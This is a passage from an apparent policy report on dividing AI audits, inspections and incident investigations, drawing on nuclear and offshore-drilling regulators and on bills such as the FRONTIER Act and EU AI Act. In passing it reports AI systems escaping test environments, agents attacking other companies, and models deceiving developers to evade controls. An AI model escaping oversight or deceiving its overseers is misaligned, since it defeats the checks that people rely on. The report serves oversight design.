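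The entries in the table are judgements about how each design would probably work for AI.

| | Single body | Separate bodies | Private auditors, public inspectors and investigators | Specialised bodies under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared expertise** | One team of model experts serves every division | Three bodies compete for the same experts | Firms learn from several clients, but the state still needs its own testers | Deep within each subject, thin between subjects |
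| **Cost** | One set of managers, laboratories and secure offices | Three sets | Less public spending, more cost to companies | High, unless the bodies share laboratories |
| **Speed** | Fast handovers, if managers agree on priorities | Each body must accept the case and learn it again | Audits can grow quickly; public follow-up may lag | Slow whenever a case crosses subjects |
| **Conflicts of role** | Investigators may have to examine their colleagues' work | Fewest | Auditors want to keep their clients | Few within a body, but members may fight over territory |
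| **Openness of companies** | Weakest, since any answer might reach the enforcers | Strongest for accident investigators | Good with auditors, who may then keep problems quiet | Varies, and staff may not know whom they can trust |
| **Freedom to criticise the checkers** | Weak without an outside reviewer | Strong | Strong if public officials also examine the auditors | Moderate, since members need each other's cooperation |

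For AI, the strongest argument for a single body is the shortage of experts. Three public bodies that each tried to hire a team able to test an unreleased model might end up with three weak teams. They could share a laboratory and its technical staff while keeping separate cases and separate leaders. But the laboratory's experts would see evidence from every case and would need rules about what to keep confidential.

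A single tester can also have a blind spot that nobody inside notices. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI, ran regular tests of face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after outside researchers published an audit that did. Its later tests found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Whichever design a government chooses, it has good reason to let outsiders repeat the official tests.

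### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. For 20 years the AEC had paid for reactor research, encouraged electricity companies to build plants, and decided whether those plants were safe enough to license. Its reactor development division also controlled much of the money for safety research. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the agency assumed. Critics questioned whether an agency that wanted more reactors could judge such doubts fairly.

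The Energy Reorganization Act gave licensing and inspection to the new NRC, and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. It also gave the NRC a research office, so that the regulator wouldn't depend on the promoters for its evidence. The government was motivated partly by safety and partly by a wish, after the 1973 oil embargo, to put its energy research in one place.

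Many of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept their old habits. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude persisted at the NRC, and that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it gave overall safety too little attention. Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five but gave their chairman more power.

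The NRC had also received a warning and failed to pass it on. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, raised concerns about the plant for months before two of the commissioners listened to him. Six days later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators there made the same mistake. Working for the same body as the people who could have warned other plants had not helped Creswell much. The NRC afterwards set up an office to analyse reports from all plants together.

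The separation has lasted more than 50 years, but Congress can change a regulator's priorities without merging it with another agency. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered MMS to be broken up. According to The Regulatory Review, he said its "three distinct and conflicting missions" impeded its work.

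Salazar first moved revenue collection to a separate office. In October 2011 the department divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which reviewed drilling permits and inspected rigs.

According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the national commission on the spill called the early changes a "significant improvement" but wanted a new, independent agency to oversee safety. It also found weaknesses that had little to do with how the regulator was organised. According to ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers, the commission found that MMS's funding had stayed flat through two decades of dramatic growth in deepwater drilling, while its rules fell behind the industry's technology.

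After the split, the two bureaus' duties were closely interconnected, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), so Interior had to write agreements on how they would coordinate. For example, one bureau reviewed a company's exploration plan and the other reviewed its drilling permit. If BSEE thought a company was unfit to operate a platform, it had to refer the matter to the leasing bureau, which would decide whether to remove the company.

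However, most of the failures that later reviews found were inside BSEE. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reported that the bureau still investigated accidents under pre-disaster policies that lacked detailed requirements for planning an inquiry or gathering evidence. BSEE also couldn't combine the results of its investigations to look for trends. MMS had set up a board for this purpose in 2009, but officials told GAO that the board produced no reports and stopped work after the disaster. Managers had thought that filing the accident reports was enough. The NRC had learned from Three Mile Island that it can be dangerous not to review such reports together.

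GAO's evidence about BSEE's Investigations and Review Unit is the most relevant to AI. In June 2010, Interior gave the unit an unusually wide brief to investigate misconduct by both the bureau's staff and the oil companies, coordinate internal audits, and assess major accidents. Many of its investigators came from law enforcement, and industry representatives told GAO that they seemed to be looking for crimes rather than for what had caused an accident. An internal evaluation in 2013 warned that companies might feel they had to consult lawyers before answering questions. Oil companies have an interest in milder investigators, but some BSEE officials agreed that the unit's reputation was making it harder to learn why accidents happened.

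Petroleum News reported that Interior defended BSEE's record by citing $40 million in fines across three cases and criminal prosecutions in three others. Those results suggest that the bureau could punish companies, but they aren't evidence against the complaint that it was learning less from them. GAO advised the bureau to explain the unit's purpose more clearly. That seems too mild a remedy, because a company's lawyers will advise caution as long as the people asking about causes can also pass the answers to prosecutors.

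A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) reported that BSEE had developed a scheme for inspecting the riskiest platforms but had not properly consulted regional staff who had tried similar schemes before. The bureau halted its pilot of the scheme in 2016 because of unclear instructions and doubts about the model that rated the risks. BSEE's clean separation from leasing evidently did not prevent it from managing its own experts badly.

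### The reunion of 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger mainly by the cost of duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, and by the burden of coordination. The bureaus already shared office locations. Erik Milito, who heads an offshore industry association, told Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that two agencies applying the same law can cause inconsistencies and delays. He represents companies that want faster permits, but GAO described similar problems with overlap in 2012.

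Burgum's order attributes the Deepwater Horizon disaster primarily to failures by companies rather than to how MMS was organised. The national commission, however, found that the job of promoting drilling had compromised the agency's safety work. Burgum still kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, so he accepts that some roles should not be combined.

Democrats in Congress asked GAO to review whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). People who had investigated the old regulator also warned of trouble (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). It is too early to know who is right. The new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on safety inspections.

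Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, notes that only three years earlier the department had strengthened the separation by moving responsibility for offshore wind safety to BSEE. The separation was easy to undo, although Stix warns that new institutions are hard to change once they exist. Salazar had created the two bureaus by departmental order, so Burgum needed only another order to merge them, whereas Congress would have to pass a law to reunite the AEC.

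Carrigan, who studied MMS for his 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, disputes the usual lesson of the disaster. He found that federal regulators with other jobs tend to perform worse than those without, but he argues that dividing the jobs can be even worse, because the work remains connected and two agencies have to coordinate it. His argument fits the early years of BSEE better than it fits the AEC, whose promoters controlled much of the safety evidence.

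Both reorganisations separated promoting an industry from regulating it, but left audits, inspections and investigations mostly together in the NRC and BSEE. They therefore support keeping an AI assurance body separate from any agency whose job is to help AI companies grow, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to divide the assurance body itself. The best evidence for dividing it comes from BSEE's investigation unit, but that is only one unit, and its managers never made its role clear.

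### A study of public and private auditors

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), asked which checks of advanced AI should be done by governments themselves. They compared nine existing systems, mostly in the United States. Eight cover aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in electricity grids and among government contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

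For each case, the researchers rated conditions such as the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. They used rough measures, such as the number of news search results for public concern and the length of technical standards as one indicator of uncertainty. They then ranked the cases by these conditions and by how involved public bodies were in designing the audits, collecting and judging the evidence, and overseeing the auditors.

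Public bodies did more of the work where the risks were critical and a few companies dominated the market, most clearly in aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private parties did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where the volume was large, the potential harm was lower and the tests were more standardized.

Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step decision. A government first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor the company does not choose. It then asks who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access needed for the number of audits. Finally, it uses both answers to decide which kind of auditor is suitable.

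For AI, the researchers propose that public bodies take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's inner workings, and involve sensitive information. Specialists appointed by the government could join them. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits, and standard tests that don't require access to a model's inner workings. The researchers estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen people collecting evidence on a single threat. They note that technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

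The study shows how governments divide such work but not which division works best, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the nine systems were. They assumed that a system works well when the auditor's characteristics match the conditions, and they acknowledge that politics and history also shaped each system.

They also use "audit" to cover tests, monitoring and reviews of a whole company, and they leave out enforcement. Under stricter definitions, their proposal gives most audits to private firms and the most sensitive inspections to the state, and it doesn't assign accident investigations to anyone. It may also overestimate how ready private firms are to do governance audits, which are well established in other industries but in AI still lack agreed criteria for what is adequate.

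If private firms do most of the audits, public inspectors will depend on them for leads. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other fields tend to start with a complaint or an estimate of risk, because agencies cannot inspect everyone. If an auditor reports a problem only to the client, the inspectors have nothing to act on.

### Rules for passing findings on

Staff need to know when they must refer a finding. GAO's 2017 review found that BSEE's adviser on staff misconduct lacked clear thresholds for sending allegations to the inspector general, which had damaged trust in the adviser's work. The Interior Department issued clearer instructions that May.

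Since 1995, US securities law has required the auditor of a listed company to tell management about a likely illegal act, unless it is clearly inconsequential. If the act is material and management does not deal with it, the auditor may have to report formally to the board, which must then notify the SEC within one business day. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns. The rule overrides the client's wish for secrecy, but it gives managers plenty of time to tamper with evidence before the SEC is told.

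AI assurance bodies could use triggers that depend on facts rather than guesses about intentions, so that an auditor who finds a gap in the records does not have to decide whether somebody lied.

| Handover | Trigger | What should cross | What should stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditors to inspectors** | Records about a live system are missing or contradict each other | The system's name and location, and the records in question | Unrelated trade secrets and interviews |
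| **Inspectors to investigators** | An undeclared system, an altered log or a possibly false report | Dated readings and secure copies of logs | Dangerous test results that the case does not need |
| **Accident investigators to inspectors** | A hazard that may still exist | The hazard and where to look for it | The names and words of protected witnesses |
| **Investigators to auditors** | A cause that may recur elsewhere in the company | The control that failed | Evidence about individuals in an open case |

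Any of these teams should also be able to alert an authority that can immediately halt a system. If showing the company its findings could lead someone to delete evidence, the team making the referral should secure the logs first.

The hardest question about barred information is whether it includes tips. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the fictional developer, tells accident investigators under a promise of protection which log will show an open route to the internet. If the investigators pass the tip to a team seeking penalties, the promise gives the engineer little protection, even if that team never reads the interview. The law should therefore bar the tip as well as the transcript. If an outside body already holds copies of the logs, the team seeking penalties can still find the same evidence on its own.

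Officials could also abuse a referral in the opposite direction, by ordering a routine audit because prosecutors want to look through a company's files. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case. But it distinguished this case from those in which the government brought a civil action solely to obtain evidence for a prosecution. An AI law could set the same limit by saying that the investigator's rules apply once auditors are acting on an investigator's instructions.

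Someone must also check that companies carry out recommendations. GAO publishes the status of each recommendation it makes. It made four about BSEE in 2017, and marked the first as implemented only after the bureau supplied documents in February 2021 showing that the changes had become routine. But GAO was judging whether the bureau had set up things such as an employee council, which is easier to document than whether staff trusted their managers.

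BSEE has a tougher method for oil companies. After an inspection or an accident, it can order an audit of a company's safety management, and the company must submit the findings and a repair plan within 60 days after the audit ends. BSEE can then audit the company again to check whether the repairs were made and whether they worked. For AI, inspectors would naturally test technical repairs, and auditors would test changes in procedure. A single public register should name who is responsible for checking each recommendation and by when, because a recommendation passed between three teams can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

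### An invented case: the model missing from the list

In this invented example, a law requires a company called Larkfield to tell a regulator within 14 days whenever it lets an AI system change the company's own code. Larkfield's safety framework also requires its head of safety to approve each such use.

In September auditors compare staff requests for this permission with the approvals. The requests are numbered 1 to 42, but only 39 have signed approvals. Staff say colleagues cancelled the other three. The auditors find records of two cancellations, but neither an approval nor a cancellation for request 31. They have no access to the live systems, so they refer the request to inspectors, with the name of the computing cluster it mentions.

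Inspectors arrive two days later and compare the systems running on the cluster with the list Larkfield gave the regulator. They find a research model that is not on the list and has been changing the company's training code for 11 weeks. They copy the logs and confirm that the model still has permission to change the code. Someone granted that permission through an administrator account that six people share, so the inspectors can prove that the deployment exists but not who authorised it.

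Investigators match the account's use to one engineer's security key, obtain the team's messages and interview the people involved. The engineer had started the model as a two-week trial, which the framework allowed without approval. The research director extended the trial five times and told a colleague to leave it off the regulator's list until after a product launch. The head of safety never knew. The investigators send their evidence about the director to the regulator. They also tell the auditors that the exemption for trials has no limit on renewals, and the auditors find two more trials that never ended.

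With a single body, the early handovers should go well, since the auditors can call the inspectors the same afternoon. Problems are more likely at the end of the case. If the body's own auditors approved the trial exemption a year earlier, its head has to publish a report that criticises them, and may prefer to focus on the director's dishonesty instead. The engineer may also refuse to explain how the trial began, because the interviewers work alongside the people who recommend penalties. An outside reviewer with the right to publish would help with the first problem, and legal protection for interviews would help with the second.

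With separate bodies, the referral could stall between the auditors and the inspectors. The inspectorate receives many letters and might treat one missing form as a paperwork error to raise at its next visit in December. By then the trial would have ended and Larkfield would have deleted the logs, which it keeps for 60 days. The law could prevent this by barring deletion of the relevant logs as soon as a referral arrives and giving the inspectorate a few days to accept the referral or refuse it in writing.

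If the auditors were private, the inspectors might never hear about request 31. The auditors would show Larkfield their draft, as auditors normally do, and the research director would have someone write a cancellation note. The contract would forbid the auditors from telling outsiders, so their report would mention a minor gap in record-keeping that the company had since corrected. To prevent this, the auditors would need a legal duty to report the gap directly to the inspectors. Accountants have a similar duty for some illegal acts, but it gives management weeks of warning, which the auditors' duty would have to avoid.

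Specialised bodies might each hold one piece of the case. The cybersecurity body knows about the shared account, the model testers have noticed an unfamiliar model in some results, an office for employee complaints has an anonymous message, and the auditors know about the missing form. None of these looks serious alone. A coordinator could put them together, but Stix warns that a larger membership can take longer to reach a common understanding before anyone acts. If the coordinator also can't order an inspection, the members may still be discussing who should lead while the model keeps changing Larkfield's code. They would need a shared case register and a rule that the first body to open a case leads it until another formally takes over.

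## How do current laws and bills share out the work?

Lawmakers have provided for audits more fully than for inspections or investigations. They have also begun to require developers to report serious incidents, but they mostly haven't decided who will investigate the causes. Public inspection exists mainly in the EU, where the European Commission can demand access to a model and test it. American officials test models only when developers agree.

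The table compares five instruments as they stood in early December 2026. "None" means that the instrument gives that work to nobody, although authorities may have general powers under other laws, as the FTC does.

| | Audit | Inspection | Investigation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (US bill, H.R. 9925)** | Yearly compliance audit by an outside firm; for the largest developers, a licensed private body also judges adequacy at least every six months | The private bodies can see systems on request; no public inspectors | Incident reports within 72 hours; officials can order an extra private assessment | Introduced in July 2026; sponsor rewriting it; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
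| **EU AI Act** | No outside audit of a model developer's whole programme | The Commission can demand access to a model and test it | Reports of serious incidents; the Commission can demand documents and information | In force; the Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026 |
| **California SB 53** | None | None | Incident reports within 15 days; the attorney general can sue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
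| **New York RAISE Act** | None | None | Incident reports within 72 hours; the attorney general can sue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **White House accord** | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Possible, if a company chooses an evaluator | None | Six companies signed in September 2026; voluntary |

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns more of this work, and in more detail, than any other American law or bill. It sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Over the past three years, a large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

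Under section 6 of the bill, companies in each tier would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below. Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess them.

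A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research but sells almost nothing would therefore face neither kind of audit, however capable its models were. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not close this gap by regulation.

### The yearly compliance audit

A large developer's auditors would check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any important departures, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had enough authority to carry it out. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result.

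A company could pass such an audit by promising very little, as the fictional developer Larkfield did with its test of 20 easy questions. The bill would partly address this by creating a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The value of a clean audit would depend heavily on those requirements.

Auditors would have a right to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. But the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or keeping copies. These precautions protect trade secrets, but auditors who keep no evidence will struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

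The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The drafting is unclear about who can see the redacted material. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. So the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits, would apparently see less of the report than the Under Secretary.

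### The six-monthly assessment by an IVO

An IVO would judge adequacy rather than compliance, using the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control.

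Few evaluators are trained to make the judgment this standard requires of an IVO. A team that can estimate how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon has no special knowledge of how much the model will contribute to medicine or economic growth. A developer could also answer an alarming finding with a more optimistic forecast of the benefits. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to check, but Congress would have to choose it.

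The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't withhold it. The company then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the government its own account, including the IVO's opinion.

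If an IVO decides between these reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. New information, unexpected abilities or important changes to a model could lead it to that conclusion. This rule resembles the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose, except that the IVO would have to notice the change. The bill does not require the company to announce each change to the IVO in advance.

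An IVO has the same broad right of access as a compliance auditor, and that right is somewhat better protected. The company may impose only "reasonable" security measures that are "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the report must describe any important limit on what the IVO could see. A company that refuses access risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The maximum for a single 30-day refusal would be $30 million, or 0.6% of the top tier's revenue threshold.

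### What the government itself could examine

The bill would let IVOs carry out inspections, since they could ask to see systems as well as papers. If Larkfield were large enough, an IVO could examine the firewall on the two clusters that the company owns. The rented cluster, where the engineer opened the route to the internet, would be harder to inspect, because the bill requires the developer to grant access but places no such duty on the owner of a rented data centre.

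No official would gain the same right. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for an IVO's unredacted report and the material behind it, but the bill doesn't let them enter a data centre, test a model, order a company to preserve its logs or question an engineer under oath. The Attorney General could sue a developer and then obtain documents and testimony through the court, but only if the government already knew enough to bring a case.

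The ad hoc assessment is the closest equivalent to an investigation. At any time, including after a serious incident, the Under Secretary could require a very large developer to obtain one or order an IVO to prepare a report. The purpose would be to repeat earlier findings, check that problems had been fixed, or monitor a change in risk. An IVO would therefore assess whether the company's precautions were still adequate. It might discover the cause of an incident in the process, but it could not compel witnesses and would not be instructed to establish who was responsible.

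The IVO might also have approved the precautions that failed. Under the bill, it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice. That gives the IVO a reason to blame the company. The bill appears to let the Under Secretary choose a different IVO for the new assessment, which would be sensible after a serious incident. Large developers below the top tier would face no ad hoc assessments.

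The government would have much stronger powers to stop a model than to examine one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years.

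If the company challenged a provisional order at a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. Most of that evidence would have to come from the company or its IVO, because the department would have no right to collect its own. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours, so the arrangement could work well when the IVO was vigilant and well informed. If the IVO missed the danger, the Secretary would struggle to prove that it existed.

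Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more options between a report and an emergency order, so that the government could make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. As introduced, the bill requires a company to respond to an IVO's recommendations but sets no penalty for rejecting them.

### Incident reports without an investigator

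A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
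- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI had an internal record of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare website by 12 August 2026, about four weeks before it emailed Australian officials. If the intrusion counted as a loss of control, a term the bill leaves undefined, OpenAI would have had to report it in Washington by about 15 August under the bill's deadline. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia or any other victim.

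Near misses, which Ortega's proposal would cover, would mostly go unreported. Larkfield's open route to the internet, for example, would not qualify for reporting unless the model had used it to escape control or someone had used it to reach the weights.

The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report, but the bill does not require anyone to investigate the event behind it. The public would learn little, because developers would report in confidence and the yearly summary to Congress, starting by January 2028, would leave out the companies' names.

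This seems inconsistent with the case one of the bill's sponsors made for it. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin referred to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, the government would hear about them sooner, but the public would still depend on the company, the press or the courts for details.

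### The bill's prospects

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI in June 2026. They later split it into separate bills because its subjects fell under as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Obernolte told an industry conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the bills could be ready for a floor vote in December.

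The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and she was considering going ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

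The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then run the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for the bill. Frank Pallone is in line to be chairman, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). That should help Trahan in the House, but President Trump could still veto the bill. At a conference on 1 December, a Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

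### State laws and the fight over preemption

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and neither requires an outside audit. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and will report them to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The attorneys general of both states can sue developers that break the rules, and they have general powers to demand documents from businesses they suspect of breaking state law. Investigators in either state would therefore probably look for violations, and might never establish why a model behaved as it did.

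California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than the one in the federal bill. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face is not known to have physically hurt anyone. OpenAI might have had to report it under the clause on deceptive models, but not simply because hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

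Illinois went further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Its legislature passed the law, SB 315, shortly before the federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Two Californian bills dealt with the supply of auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not have required any developer to hire one. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and the deadline for passing most bills in that two-year session was 31 August 2026.

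Congress could override much of this state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding the disclosure of severe risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

State duties could end well before federal ones replaced them. The bill has no delay before the clause takes effect, but developers would have at least a year from enactment to hire their first compliance auditor. IVOs would take longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If officials used all 180 days and issued a licence immediately afterwards, these developers would have about 18 months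 from enactment to hire one, and the first report could come up to six months later.

Trahan's revision would remove most of this problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her office's outline of 19 November changes the clause to set a minimum, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audits if they went further than the federal ones. Somebody would have to decide which law was more protective, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. The comparison would be hard if, for example, a state required audits less often but gave its auditors more access.

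Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, wants a single national standard because companies operate in every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied at the December conference that states must be able to respond as the technology changes. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That would make most of the audits and investigations considered here federal work, whatever happened to state rules on subjects such as child safety.

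### The EU's powers to demand information and test models

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has the clearest public power to inspect a model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can make the developer of a general-purpose model hand over the documents the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline.

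Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself when the information it has received is not enough to settle whether the developer complies. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate severe risks, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations and can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

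These powers would let officials run their own tests on a model even if its developer objected, which CAISI cannot do. But the two articles do not provide for visits to a company's offices or data centres, or for compulsory interviews. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest platforms. The AI Act's separate rules on finished AI systems draw on wider powers from product safety law, which can include visits, but those powers concern different duties. At Larkfield, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask for the March network logs. If the company had already deleted them, testing the model would not reveal the open route.

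Article 101 lets the Commission back these demands with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A contested case takes longer than a few months, so nobody can yet judge how firmly the Commission will act, or whether its technical staff can test a model supplied by a reluctant company.

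The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit of this work as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, with some exceptions. The EU therefore has fairly strong arrangements for examining a model and weaker ones for examining the company that built it, which is almost the reverse of the FRONTIER Act.

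### Pledges and proposals

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own examiner, who need examine only one model. The accord gives officials no access, and a company can abandon it without breaking the law. The FTC might be able to act if a company continued to advertise a promise it no longer kept.

Newer proposals mostly add other measures to incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory reporting, a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and rules on who is liable for harm. Liability rules would leave some of the investigating to the courts, because people who sue can demand evidence. But lawsuits are slow, and most end in a settlement that may keep the facts private.

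Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Keith reports that legislators there are also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Schruers argued that legislators must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from international standards bodies. His association represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, but auditors would struggle to judge adequacy without agreed criteria.

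The proposal that comes closest to naming an investigator is informal. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators and, unlike a committee, cannot issue subpoenas. It might get early information from cooperative companies but could do little if a company refused to talk.

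A law could fill this gap without creating a large agency. It could give one public body the power to open an inquiry after a reported incident, order companies to preserve evidence, and obtain records and testimony. The FRONTIER Act already provides for the incident reports that would prompt such inquiries and for IVOs that could help with the technical work, but it gives no one the authority to lead an inquiry.

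### Which instruments reach internal use

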